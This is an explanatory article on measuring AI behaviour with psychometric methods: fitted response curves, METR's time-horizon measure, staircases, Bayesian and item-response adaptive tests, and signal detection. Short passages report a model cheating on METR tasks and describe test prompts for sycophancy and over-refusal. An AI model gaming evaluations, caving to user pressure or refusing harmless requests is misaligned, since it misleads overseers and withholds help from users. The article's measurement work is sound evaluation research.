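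*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used this approach on 50 computational mathematics problems that 25 model configurations had attempted. Holmes and Schmitt resampled whole problems, so their intervals reflect how much the results would change with a different set of similar problems. However, they discarded resamples that gave no finite estimate. This can make an interval too narrow, since a fit often fails because the data barely constrain the threshold.

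### Curves that fit badly and still give a number

Fitting software usually returns a threshold even if the curve is unsuitable. If the assistant refused most $100,000 payments outright and asked about only 12 of the 40, a logistic fitted to the counts would put the threshold near $14,000, even though the assistant asked about half of the $1,000 payments and 82.5% of the $10,000 ones.

The tested levels can also miss the rising part of the curve. An assistant that never asks at $10 or $100 and always asks from $1,000 upwards has a threshold somewhere between $100 and $1,000, but the counts don't show where. Any steep enough slope fits these counts, so software may report an enormous slope with a meaningless standard error, or stop at an arbitrary value. The developer needs to test amounts in between, such as $200 and $500.

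Extrapolation is even riskier. If the developer had tested only $10, $100 and $1,000, the fitted 90% point would still be near $30,000, thirty times the largest amount tested. Its interval would run from about $3,000 to $280,000, compared with $10,000 to $81,000 with all five amounts. Even this wider interval assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond $1,000, where there would be no data to check it.

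A smooth curve can also be an average of abrupt switches, as with the ten wordings that each switched at a different amount. If the assistant had a 50% chance of asking a question each time it received a $1,000 request, all eight runs of a request would agree only once in 128 cases. If most requests get the same response in all eight runs, rerunning a request the assistant got wrong will rarely help.

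### METR's time horizon

The best-known response curve in AI evaluation comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The stimulus level is the time a human takes to complete the task, and the response is whether the model succeeds.

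The version METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Contractors attempt the tasks under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no good measurement exists, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

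Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. The curve is a logistic with no guess or lapse rate, and it falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, meaning that its log odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. To reach 80% success, the log odds must rise by ln 4 = 1.39, which takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings. That divides the task length by about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. With a slope of 1.0, it would be about 23 minutes.

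At 99% success, the slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of only 18 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks or a different method could change the results greatly. Estimates at such high success rates also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Holmes and Schmitt also tried a curve in which each extra minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, so success decays exponentially with task length. Under that curve, a 60-minute horizon at 50% implies 19 minutes at 80% and 52 seconds at 99%. They found moderate support for it, but only after averaging problems into bins, which removes much of the variation between individual problems.

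The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on each two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

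The fit can also disagree with the data near the horizon. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four. The logistic fit put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on most of the one- to two-hour tasks. There were few tasks of these lengths, so the pattern may be partly chance, but the published horizon depended on the curve's assumed shape as well as on results near an hour.

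### How much the modelling choices matter

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined these choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most of the data lie at task lengths where it usually succeeds, and a shallower curve through those points reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

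Barry then tried other changes. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon estimate was the most sensitive to them, because the model had the longest horizon at the time and few tasks were long enough to constrain its curve.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected logistic | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8 hours |
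| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Approximate correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The second row shows lapse bias. Improving the model's record on the easiest tasks lowered its 50% horizon by a quarter, because a few surprising failures no longer flattened the fitted curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Inspired by research on how often people fail at trivial tasks, Barry also tried multiplying the curve by 0.995, which amounts to a lapse rate of 0.5%. Across all the reasonable curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

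A single slope for all models best predicted results on unseen task families, which suggests that the data don't support a separate slope for each model. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so publishing both adds no information about how the models differ.

The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. These errors mix easier and harder tasks at each recorded length, which flattens the curve and makes the 80% horizon too short. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long. The correction in the table works by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizon changes and extrapolating back to no noise. Barry considers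 the result very uncertain. A cruder correction, which capped every task at eight hours, reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

Even these effects are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR's intervals come from a bootstrap over task families, then tasks, then attempts, and often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the upper half of that range is extrapolation. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, had already written in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

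ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human task times through the whole analysis. The intervals for individual models widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate, so the trend can be more reliable than any single model's horizon. The growth rate would be wrong if the error changed with task length, for example if METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test whether this happened.

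### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They compared four statistical models:

- METR's original logistic, with a separate slope for each AI.
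- A logistic with one slope for all AIs, which they used as the baseline.
- Model 1, which replaces the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all AIs.
- Model 2, which also gives each task its own difficulty, as in item response theory, and allows for similarities within task families and between repeated runs.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and had each model predict results for families left out of its fit. They scored the predictions in four ways. The log score and the Brier score evaluate the predicted probabilities, and the other two scores evaluate the 80% and 50% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one, so the total penalty rises quickly when the horizon is too long. For the 50% horizon, both penalties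 are 0.5. Using each score with three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons.

Models 1 and 2 had better average scores than the baseline on all 12. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AIs, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest AIs, the three curves were nearly the same.

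The new models fit better because difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Thresholds in the flat range are also hard to measure, because a small change in the success rate shifts the 50% point a long way. Some of the revised horizons in this range fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

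Nguyen and Fithian also measured how strongly repeated runs agree. If runs were independent given the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Model 2 accounts for this by giving each pair of AI and task its own success probability, drawn from a distribution around the predicted one. Repeated runs of the same pair then count for less than independent runs would.

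Model 2 also gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space the AIs well by general ability on these tasks, while its labels in minutes are less accurate between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the horizons, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line model would not reveal.

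### The measure in late 2026

When METR (2026) introduced the 228-task version of its task suite in January, it acknowledged that the suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In May it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so if a model succeeds on nearly everything shorter, METR has very little data for fitting the falling part of the curve.

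The estimate can also depend heavily on how cheating is scored. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these figures robust. The two higher figures are also far longer than the longest task in the suite.

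On 20 November, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

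For the update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 50% point can't be estimated from a success rate of zero, so the horizon of a working week can't be applied to such work, even if it would take a person the same number of hours.

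## Finding a threshold with fewer trials

The payment assistant's developer ran 200 trials across five amounts, but some gave more information about the threshold than others. With a logistic curve, the information from a trial is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the assistant asks for confirmation. This is 0.25 at $1,000, where the assistant asks half the time, and only about 0.05 at $10 and $100,000, where its response is almost certain. About 100 trials at $1,000 would have located the threshold as precisely as the 200 trials did. If the curve were four times as steep, about 40 trials at $1,000 would have matched the 200, because trials at the other four amounts would have given almost no information.

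The developer can't put every trial at the threshold without already knowing where it is, so adaptive procedures use the responses so far to choose the next stimulus level.

### Running a staircase

The simplest adaptive procedure is the one-up one-down staircase. The developer starts from a guess, say $8,000. If the assistant asks for confirmation, the next payment is half as large, and if it pays without asking, the next is twice as large. Every trial uses a new conversation and a request drawn at random from a large set. A reversal is a trial at which the amount stops falling and starts to rise, or the other way round. A run of 17 trials might go like this:

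| Trials | Amounts | Responses | Reversal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | $8,000, $4,000, $2,000, $1,000, $500 | asked four times, then paid | $500 |
| 6–7 | $1,000, $2,000 | paid, then asked | $2,000 |
| 8–9 | $1,000, $500 | asked, then paid | $500 |
| 10 | $1,000 | asked | $1,000 |
| 11–12 | $500, $250 | asked, then paid | $250 |
| 13–15 | $500, $1,000, $2,000 | paid twice, then asked | $2,000 |
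| 16 | $1,000 | paid | $1,000 |
| 17 | $2,000 | asked | $2,000 |

The usual estimate of the threshold is the average of the reversals. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight reversals and averaging an even number, so that peaks and valleys count equally. The steps here are ratios, so the developer takes the geometric mean, which is about $920.

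That estimate is close to the true threshold of $1,000, but partly by luck. Because the curve is so shallow, 17 trials near the threshold can locate it only to within a factor of about 4.5 in either direction. The staircase would need about 110 trials to match the precision of the 200 fixed trials.

If a staircase's steps are too large, many trials land far from the threshold, and if they are too small, it takes many trials to get there. Levitt suggests starting with large steps and shrinking them. The developer could change the amount tenfold until the first reversal and twofold after that.

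A developer can use a staircase without assuming a particular formula for the curve. Levitt lists four common assumptions of threshold experiments and says a staircase needs only one of them, that positive responses become more likely as the level rises.

If the developer can switch sampling off, bisection is a faster way to find the amount at which the system switches from paying to asking under each wording. The developer tests the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, keeps the half in which the response changes, and repeats. Seven trials narrow a range of $10–$100,000 to two amounts about 7% apart. Forty wordings would take 280 trials and yield forty switching amounts, which trace the whole curve for that set of wordings. But a single stray response makes bisection keep the wrong half and never return to the other, whereas a staircase recovers.

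### Where a staircase settles

A staircase stays near the level where its upward and downward movements balance. Under the one-up one-down rule, the amount falls with probability *p* and rises with probability 1 − *p*, so the movements balance when *p* is 50%.

The developer can find a higher point on the curve by requiring more than one question in a row before each downward step. In a two-down one-up staircase, the amount falls only after the assistant has asked twice in a row at the same level, and rises after any payment made without asking. The probability of two questions in a row is *p*². Upward and downward steps balance when *p*² = 1/2, so *p* is 70.7%. Requiring three questions in a row gives *p*³ = 1/2, so *p* is 79.4%.

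The reverse rule raises the amount only after two payments in a row without a question and lowers it after any question. It settles at the amount where (1 − *p*)² = 1/2, so the assistant asks 29.3% of the time. On the fitted payment curve, the 29.3% point is about $260 and the 70.7% point is about $3,900. Levitt ran two such staircases together, switching between them at random. The distance between their results can be used to estimate the curve's slope.

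These rules reach only a few fixed percentages. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed changing the level after every trial but using different step sizes. The average movement is zero when

(step up) × (1 − *p*) = (step down) × *p*

so the ratio of the upward step to the downward step is *p*/(1 − *p*). For a 75% target the ratio is three to one. The developer could divide the amount by 1.25 after each question and multiply it by 1.25³, or nearly 2, after each unquestioned payment. In Kaernbach's simulations, this method needed about 10% less testing time than the two-down one-up rule for the same precision.

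A 90% target needs a ratio of nine to one, and a 95% target needs nineteen to one. High targets are risky if the assistant has a lapse rate. For example, an assistant that fails to ask about 10% of even the largest payments never reaches 95%. At large payments, the amount would rise 19 steps on about one trial in ten and fall one step on the other nine, so the staircase would climb indefinitely.

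The one-up one-down rule also fails in two-option forced choice, where guessing gives 50% correct. At any level the observer can detect, correct answers outnumber errors, so the stimulus keeps getting weaker until the observer is guessing. Kaernbach regards 75%, halfway between chance and perfect performance, as the natural target. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* that an earlier study of drivers' sense of acceleration used the one-up one-down rule in a two-option task, so its estimates may be smaller than the differences drivers can reliably detect. In their own experiment, they made the upward step twice the downward one, which targets 67%, and then fitted a curve to all the trials instead of averaging the reversals.

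### Bayesian procedures

A Bayesian procedure chooses the next level using all the previous responses, rather than only the last few as a staircase does. It assigns a probability to every possible threshold and updates these probabilities after each trial. The best-known early version is QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983.

The developer first chooses a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible threshold before testing. Suppose the developer considers five thresholds equally likely and, for simplicity, already knows the slope of the curve. The first trial is at $1,000, and the assistant asks for confirmation. It would do so 95% of the time if its threshold were $10, but only 5% of the time if its threshold were $100,000. The developer multiplies each threshold's probability by the chance of the observed response given that threshold, then rescales the results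 to add up to 100%.

| Possible threshold | Before testing | After it asks at $1,000 | After it then pays at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 38% | 14% |
| $100 | 20% | 33% | 34% |
| $1,000 | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| $10,000 | 20% | 7% | 14% |
| $100,000 | 20% | 2% | 4% |

QUEST sets the next trial at the most probable threshold, while a related method called ZEST uses the average of the possible thresholds, weighted by their probabilities. After the first response, that average is close to $100 on a logarithmic scale, so the second trial is at $100. The assistant pays without asking, and the average moves to about $400.

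Psi, a 1999 method, chooses the level that should reduce uncertainty the most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, *H*, which is zero when a single threshold has all the probability and largest when all thresholds are equally likely. For each candidate level *x*, it computes

expected gain(*x*) = *H*(now) − average of *H*(after the response)

where the average weights each possible response by its current probability. Psi can also estimate the slope at the same time as the threshold. Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024), in *NEST*, describe a successor, QUEST+, that allows more than two kinds of response. It would suit an assistant that may pay, ask or refuse. For stimuli that vary in several ways at once, such as amount, recipient and country, they replace the formula for the curve with a small neural network. Another limitation of Psi is that it looks only one trial ahead. Huang, Wen and colleagues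 (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a network to choose trials for their value over a whole sequence.

Testing stops when the budget runs out or when the interval containing, say, 95% of the probability is narrow enough. With few trials, a confident but wrong prior can distort the result. One remedy is to base the prior on a quick, coarse staircase run first. *Multisensory Integration and Sensory Substitution Across Vision, Audition, and Haptics* (2025) describes an experiment with people that did this for QUEST.

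In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-option test of depth perception with 60, 90 or 120 trials. They compared five Bayesian methods, including ZEST and Psi, with a fixed design that spread its trials over nine stimulus levels. When performance rose steadily with the stimulus, every Bayesian method had a median bias below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for the fixed design. The middle half of the Bayesian estimates spanned less than 35% of the threshold, compared with more than 50% for the fixed design. The best methods were two variants of Psi that choose trials to learn about the threshold and not the slope. With 60 trials, they were about as precise as ordinary Psi with 120.

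The fixed design was at a disadvantage because its nine levels had to cover a 3,000-fold range. Chopin and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters usually concentrate their levels around the likely threshold, and that the fixed design would have been less biased if its fit had estimated the lapse rate. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of adapting when the threshold could be almost anywhere. It included neither staircases nor QUEST, so it doesn't show how they rank.

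Performance sometimes rises and then falls, as it does in depth perception when the difference between the two eyes' images becomes too large. In these cases, every method that assumed a steadily rising curve had a median bias above 4,000%. Using a formula that allowed for a fall brought the bias below 5%.

The same failure could happen with the payment assistant. Suppose it refuses most $100,000 payments. The developer starts a staircase at that amount and counts only questions as positive responses. Each refusal then counts as a negative response and makes the next payment larger, which makes another refusal more likely, so the staircase moves away from the threshold.

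Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers who answered at random. With the formula that allowed for a fall, the fixed design still produced a measurable threshold for more than half of them, and ordinary Psi did for more than a fifth. The two best variants of Psi produced one about 4% of the time with 60 trials and about 0.15% with 120. A staircase can also produce a false threshold. If the assistant ignored the amount and asked about half of all payments, the staircase would move up and down at random, but its reversals could still be averaged to give an apparent threshold. Starting several staircases at very different amounts would expose the problem, because they would not converge.

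### Response bias in a staircase

In a yes/no staircase without catch trials, an observer's reluctance to say "yes" drives the stimulus level up just as poor detection does.

*A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* (Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 74 people and analysed the data from 69 of them. Participants looked for faint gray circles in a checkerboard shown for a twentieth of a second. Each person completed four threshold procedures of 200 trials, then 100 test trials at each of the four resulting contrasts. Half of the test trials contained no circles.

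One procedure was a two-down one-up staircase in which every trial contained circles. Another, which Tarasi and colleagues call the bias-free staircase, used blocks of ten trials, five with circles and five without. After each block, they averaged the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers, then set the contrast for the next block:

- At 90% or above, they lowered the contrast by four points.
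- Between 70% and 90%, they lowered it by one point.
- At exactly 70%, they left it unchanged.
- Between 50% and 70%, they raised it by one point.
- At 50% or below, they raised it by four points.

The threshold, calculated as the average contrast of the last three blocks, was 33 points, compared with 44 for the ordinary staircase. Both procedures had a 70% target, but in the test trials participants were right 71% of the time at the bias-free threshold and 84% at the ordinary one. Tarasi and colleagues conclude that ordinary procedures overestimate thresholds because participants differ in their criteria. Most of their participants were reluctant to report circles.

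Much of this gap arises because the ordinary staircase targets 70% hits, while the bias-free one targets 70% correct over both kinds of trial. These are equivalent for an observer with no bias. But the false-alarm rate in the ordinary staircase's test trials was only 8%, and an observer with that rate and 70% hits is right on 81% of trials. The 84% result is therefore close to what the ordinary staircase should produce with cautious observers. It is an error only if the experimenter wanted to measure how well people can detect the circles.

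The bias-free staircase doesn't entirely remove the effect of the criterion either. With a d' of 1.5, an unbiased observer would be right on 77% of balanced trials, while one as cautious as Tarasi's participants were at the bias-free threshold would be right on about 72%. The cautious observer would therefore need a somewhat stronger stimulus than the unbiased one to reach 70%.

The payment developer can use an ordinary staircase to predict the amount at which users will see a question. To learn whether the assistant can recognise payments that need checking, the developer could run blocks that mix those payments with pre-approved ones of the same amount.

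### Adaptive tests for language models

Most benchmark questions have no amount or contrast to turn up or down. Item response theory gets around this by estimating each question's difficulty from how other models answered it. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and a model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. For a given model, difficulty therefore plays the part of the stimulus level, and ability is its 50% threshold. A fuller version adds a slope and a guess rate for each question.

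Once each question has an estimated difficulty, a test can adapt to the model taking it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, ATLAS, built from the answers of more than 3,000 models to five benchmarks. ATLAS starts with a question of average difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then picks the next question at random from the five that would be most informative at that ability. It stops when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500.

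Li and colleagues report that ATLAS needs up to 90% fewer questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it used 41 of 5,600 questions to estimate ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. A random sample of 100 questions gave an error of 0.240. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Fluid Benchmarking, a similar system calibrated on 102 models, cut the number of questions fifty-fold on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

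The savings are smaller if a developer only wants a model's overall accuracy and could ask 100 random questions instead. On HellaSwag, ATLAS estimates that accuracy with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the random questions. On WinoGrande, another reasoning test, the average error is 4.8 points with 70 adaptive questions and 4.9 with 100 random ones. Adaptation saves 30 to 60 questions per model in these comparisons, but it first requires answers from thousands of models.

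Adaptive tests are more useful for separating models with similar accuracy. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder questions. When Li and colleagues split a benchmark in half, rankings by ability also agreed more closely between the two halves than rankings by accuracy did.

Question difficulties can become outdated. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in ability rose from 0.08–0.12 to 0.13–0.16. If newer models find some question types much easier than older ones did, an adaptive test will select the wrong questions, and its standard error can still be small.

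### Prompts that a model passes half the time

A fixed set of questions also lacks items of suitable difficulty when a model is much stronger or weaker than those used for calibration. Wang and colleagues address this with Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for prompts that a model passes about half the time and writes new ones where necessary. Two of its categories are over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, and sycophancy, in which it gives up a correct answer under pressure from the user.

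Wang and colleagues made the prompts by combining a basic request with features that make it harder to pass. In the sycophancy test, the basic request is a factual question and an added feature might be a persuasive objection. Nine reference models answered each prompt 40 times. The researchers kept a prompt if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 299 prompts for over-refusal and 416 for sycophancy. They then used the Rasch model to estimate each prompt's difficulty.

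A new model first takes an adaptive test made from these prompts. If its ability appears to lie outside the range of the reference models, a search program tries new combinations on it. Each combination receives a score of

1 − 2 × |pass rate − 0.5|

which is highest when the model passes half the time. If a prompt is too easy, the program tends to add more features next time, and if it is too hard, it tends to use fewer. This part of the search resembles a staircase, although the program is also learning which requests and features work best. The nine reference models then answer the new prompts, which places them on the existing scale.

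To test the search, Wang and colleagues ran it on each of the nine reference models. According to the Rasch model, the reference models' average pass rates on the resulting prompts were between 48% and 61% for over-refusal and between 39% and 54% for sycophancy, so the search usually came fairly close to its target. Predictions for single prompts were much less accurate. They typically differed from observed pass rates by 14 to 26 percentage points, while chance variation over 40 trials would produce a difference of about 8. A single difficulty score therefore describes a prompt only roughly, probably because a prompt that is hard for one model may be easier for others.

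The adaptive test can also fail to show that a model is outside its range. On the sycophancy scale, the reference models ranged from −2.44 to 2.18. The full set of prompts gave Phi-4-reasoning-plus an ability of 3.13, but the adaptive test gave it 1.78, which is within that range. A rule based only on the adaptive estimate would therefore not have added harder prompts. On a prompt of difficulty 1.78, the full-set estimate predicts a pass rate of 79%, and the adaptive estimate predicts 50%. After new prompts were added, the full set gave 2.96 and the adaptive test gave 2.35.

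Prompts at the boundary are efficient for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model fails in use. Every model should pass about half of the prompts written for its boundary, whether it refuses one harmless request in ten or one in ten thousand. Boundary prompts may also be unusual, since repeated runs by one AI on a METR task usually all succeeded or all failed.

### Deciding when to stop

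A developer can also save trials without choosing questions adaptively, by stopping when the result is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It can stop repeating a single question, or end the test of a whole task, when a 97% interval for the success rate is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. It can also stop when more trials barely narrow the interval. The tool doesn't need calibrated question difficulties, but the questions must come in random order.

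In nine trial evaluations, most with 200 questions and ten runs of each, optstop would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The resulting scores differed from the scores from the full evaluations by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were large partly because so many runs of each question were planned, and an evaluation that ran each question once or twice would have had less to cut.

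The number of trials needed for a given precision depends heavily on the rate being measured. An interval 5 points wide takes about 1,900 independent trials if the true rate is 50%, but only about 150 if it is 2%. This makes early stopping dangerous for rare events. After 150 trials without a case, the true rate could still be 2%, which would matter a great deal if the event were an agent moving money without permission. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop.

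In Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that choosing questions adaptively can invalidate the stopping rule, so a developer shouldn't simply add optstop to a system like ATLAS.

A test can also stop when its estimate settles. *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an adaptive test of mathematical proof that ends when a model's ability score has changed by less than 0.01 over ten rounds. A stable score can still be inaccurate if the test uses the wrong difficulty ratings for its problems.

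### When adaptation is worthwhile

A short search in December 2026 found no published study that ran a true up-down staircase on a language model, though some may exist. The adaptive methods in use mostly select questions from a calibrated set, as ATLAS does, or search for new prompts, as Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does.

One likely reason is that trials on a language model are often cheap and can run at the same time. If each payment request costs a tenth of a cent to run, 200 trials cost 20 cents and may finish within a minute. A staircase would save about 9 cents, but each trial would have to wait for the one before it. The fixed design also measures the whole curve.

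Adapting is much more worthwhile when each trial is a long agent run. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $200 a run, reducing 200 trials to 110 would save $18,000. But if each run took eight hours, 110 runs in sequence would take more than five weeks. Running them in batches of ten and choosing new levels after each batch would take less than four days. Bayesian procedures allow this because they can update on several responses at once.

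An adaptive procedure is a poor choice when the rest of the curve matters more than the threshold. The 17-trial staircase tested nothing above $8,000, so it did not measure how often the assistant sends $100,000 without asking. For most users, that rate matters more than whether the 50% threshold is $900 or $1,100. A developer with an expensive test could first run a few trials at widely spaced amounts to check that the curve rises, then use an adaptive procedure to find the threshold, and save some trials for the largest payments.

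## Separating sensitivity from response bias

Two payment assistants each handle 200 payments, 100 of which the user has approved in advance. The first assistant asks for confirmation on 90 of the unapproved payments and 30 of the approved ones. The second asks on 70 of the unapproved payments and 10 of the approved ones. Both make the right choice on 160 payments, or 80%, but the first asks three times as many needless questions and the second lets through three times as many unapproved payments.

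### Calculating d' and c

The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence in favour of asking follows a bell curve for each kind of payment. The two curves have the same standard deviation, but the one for unapproved payments has a higher average. Sensitivity and criterion then follow from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *FA*:

*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*FA*)] / 2

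The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the averages of the two curves. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between them, so it is positive when the assistant is reluctant to ask and negative when it asks readily.

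| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(*H*) | z(*FA*) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 90% | 30% | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Second assistant | 70% | 10% | 0.524 | −1.282 | 1.81 | +0.38 |

The two assistants tell the payments apart equally well and differ only in how readily they ask. With 100 payments of each kind, the 95% interval for each d' is about 1.4 to 2.2, so their true sensitivities could still differ somewhat. The interval for each c extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate, so the difference in criterion is clear.

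The best criterion depends on how bad each mistake is. If half of all payments are unapproved and both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is zero, which would raise accuracy to 82%. If letting through an unapproved payment is ten times as bad as asking a needless question, the best c is −ln(10)/d', or −1.27. The assistant would then ask about 98.5% of unapproved payments but also about 64.5% of approved ones, and only a higher d' would reduce both kinds of mistake.

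### ROC curves and unequal variances

If a developer makes an assistant more likely to ask without changing its sensitivity, its hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. Both assistants fall on the same curve, which also passes through 82% hits and 18% false alarms, where c is zero.

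The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random unapproved payment gives the assistant more evidence than a random approved one. It is 0.5 for an assistant that can't tell them apart and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. With equal variances, the AUC is the proportion whose z-value is d'/√2, so a d' of 1.81 corresponds to an AUC of 0.90. Yes/no answers give only one point on the curve. Experimenters trace the rest by asking for confidence ratings or reading the probability of each answer word, then treating each value as a possible criterion.

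The formula for d' can mislead if the two variances differ. Unapproved payments might vary more than approved ones, because some are obvious frauds and others look ordinary. Suppose the standard deviation for unapproved payments is twice that for approved ones, and the two averages differ by twice the smaller standard deviation. The table shows what happens as the assistant becomes more reluctant to ask.

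| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 |

The calculated d' doubles although the evidence is the same in every row, and the AUC stays at 0.81. The cause is unequal variances, which can be seen by plotting z(*H*) against z(*FA*). The slope of that line equals the standard deviation for approved payments divided by the one for unapproved payments. It is 0.5 here and would be 1 if the variances were equal. If the slope is far from 1, researchers can use the AUC or d<sub>a</sub>, which divides the distance between the averages by the root mean square of the two standard deviations.

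When an assistant asks about all 100 unapproved payments, its hit rate is 1 and d' has no finite value, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a response to the count and one trial to the total, which turns 100 out of 100 into 100.5 out of 101. The highest possible d' then depends on the number of trials.

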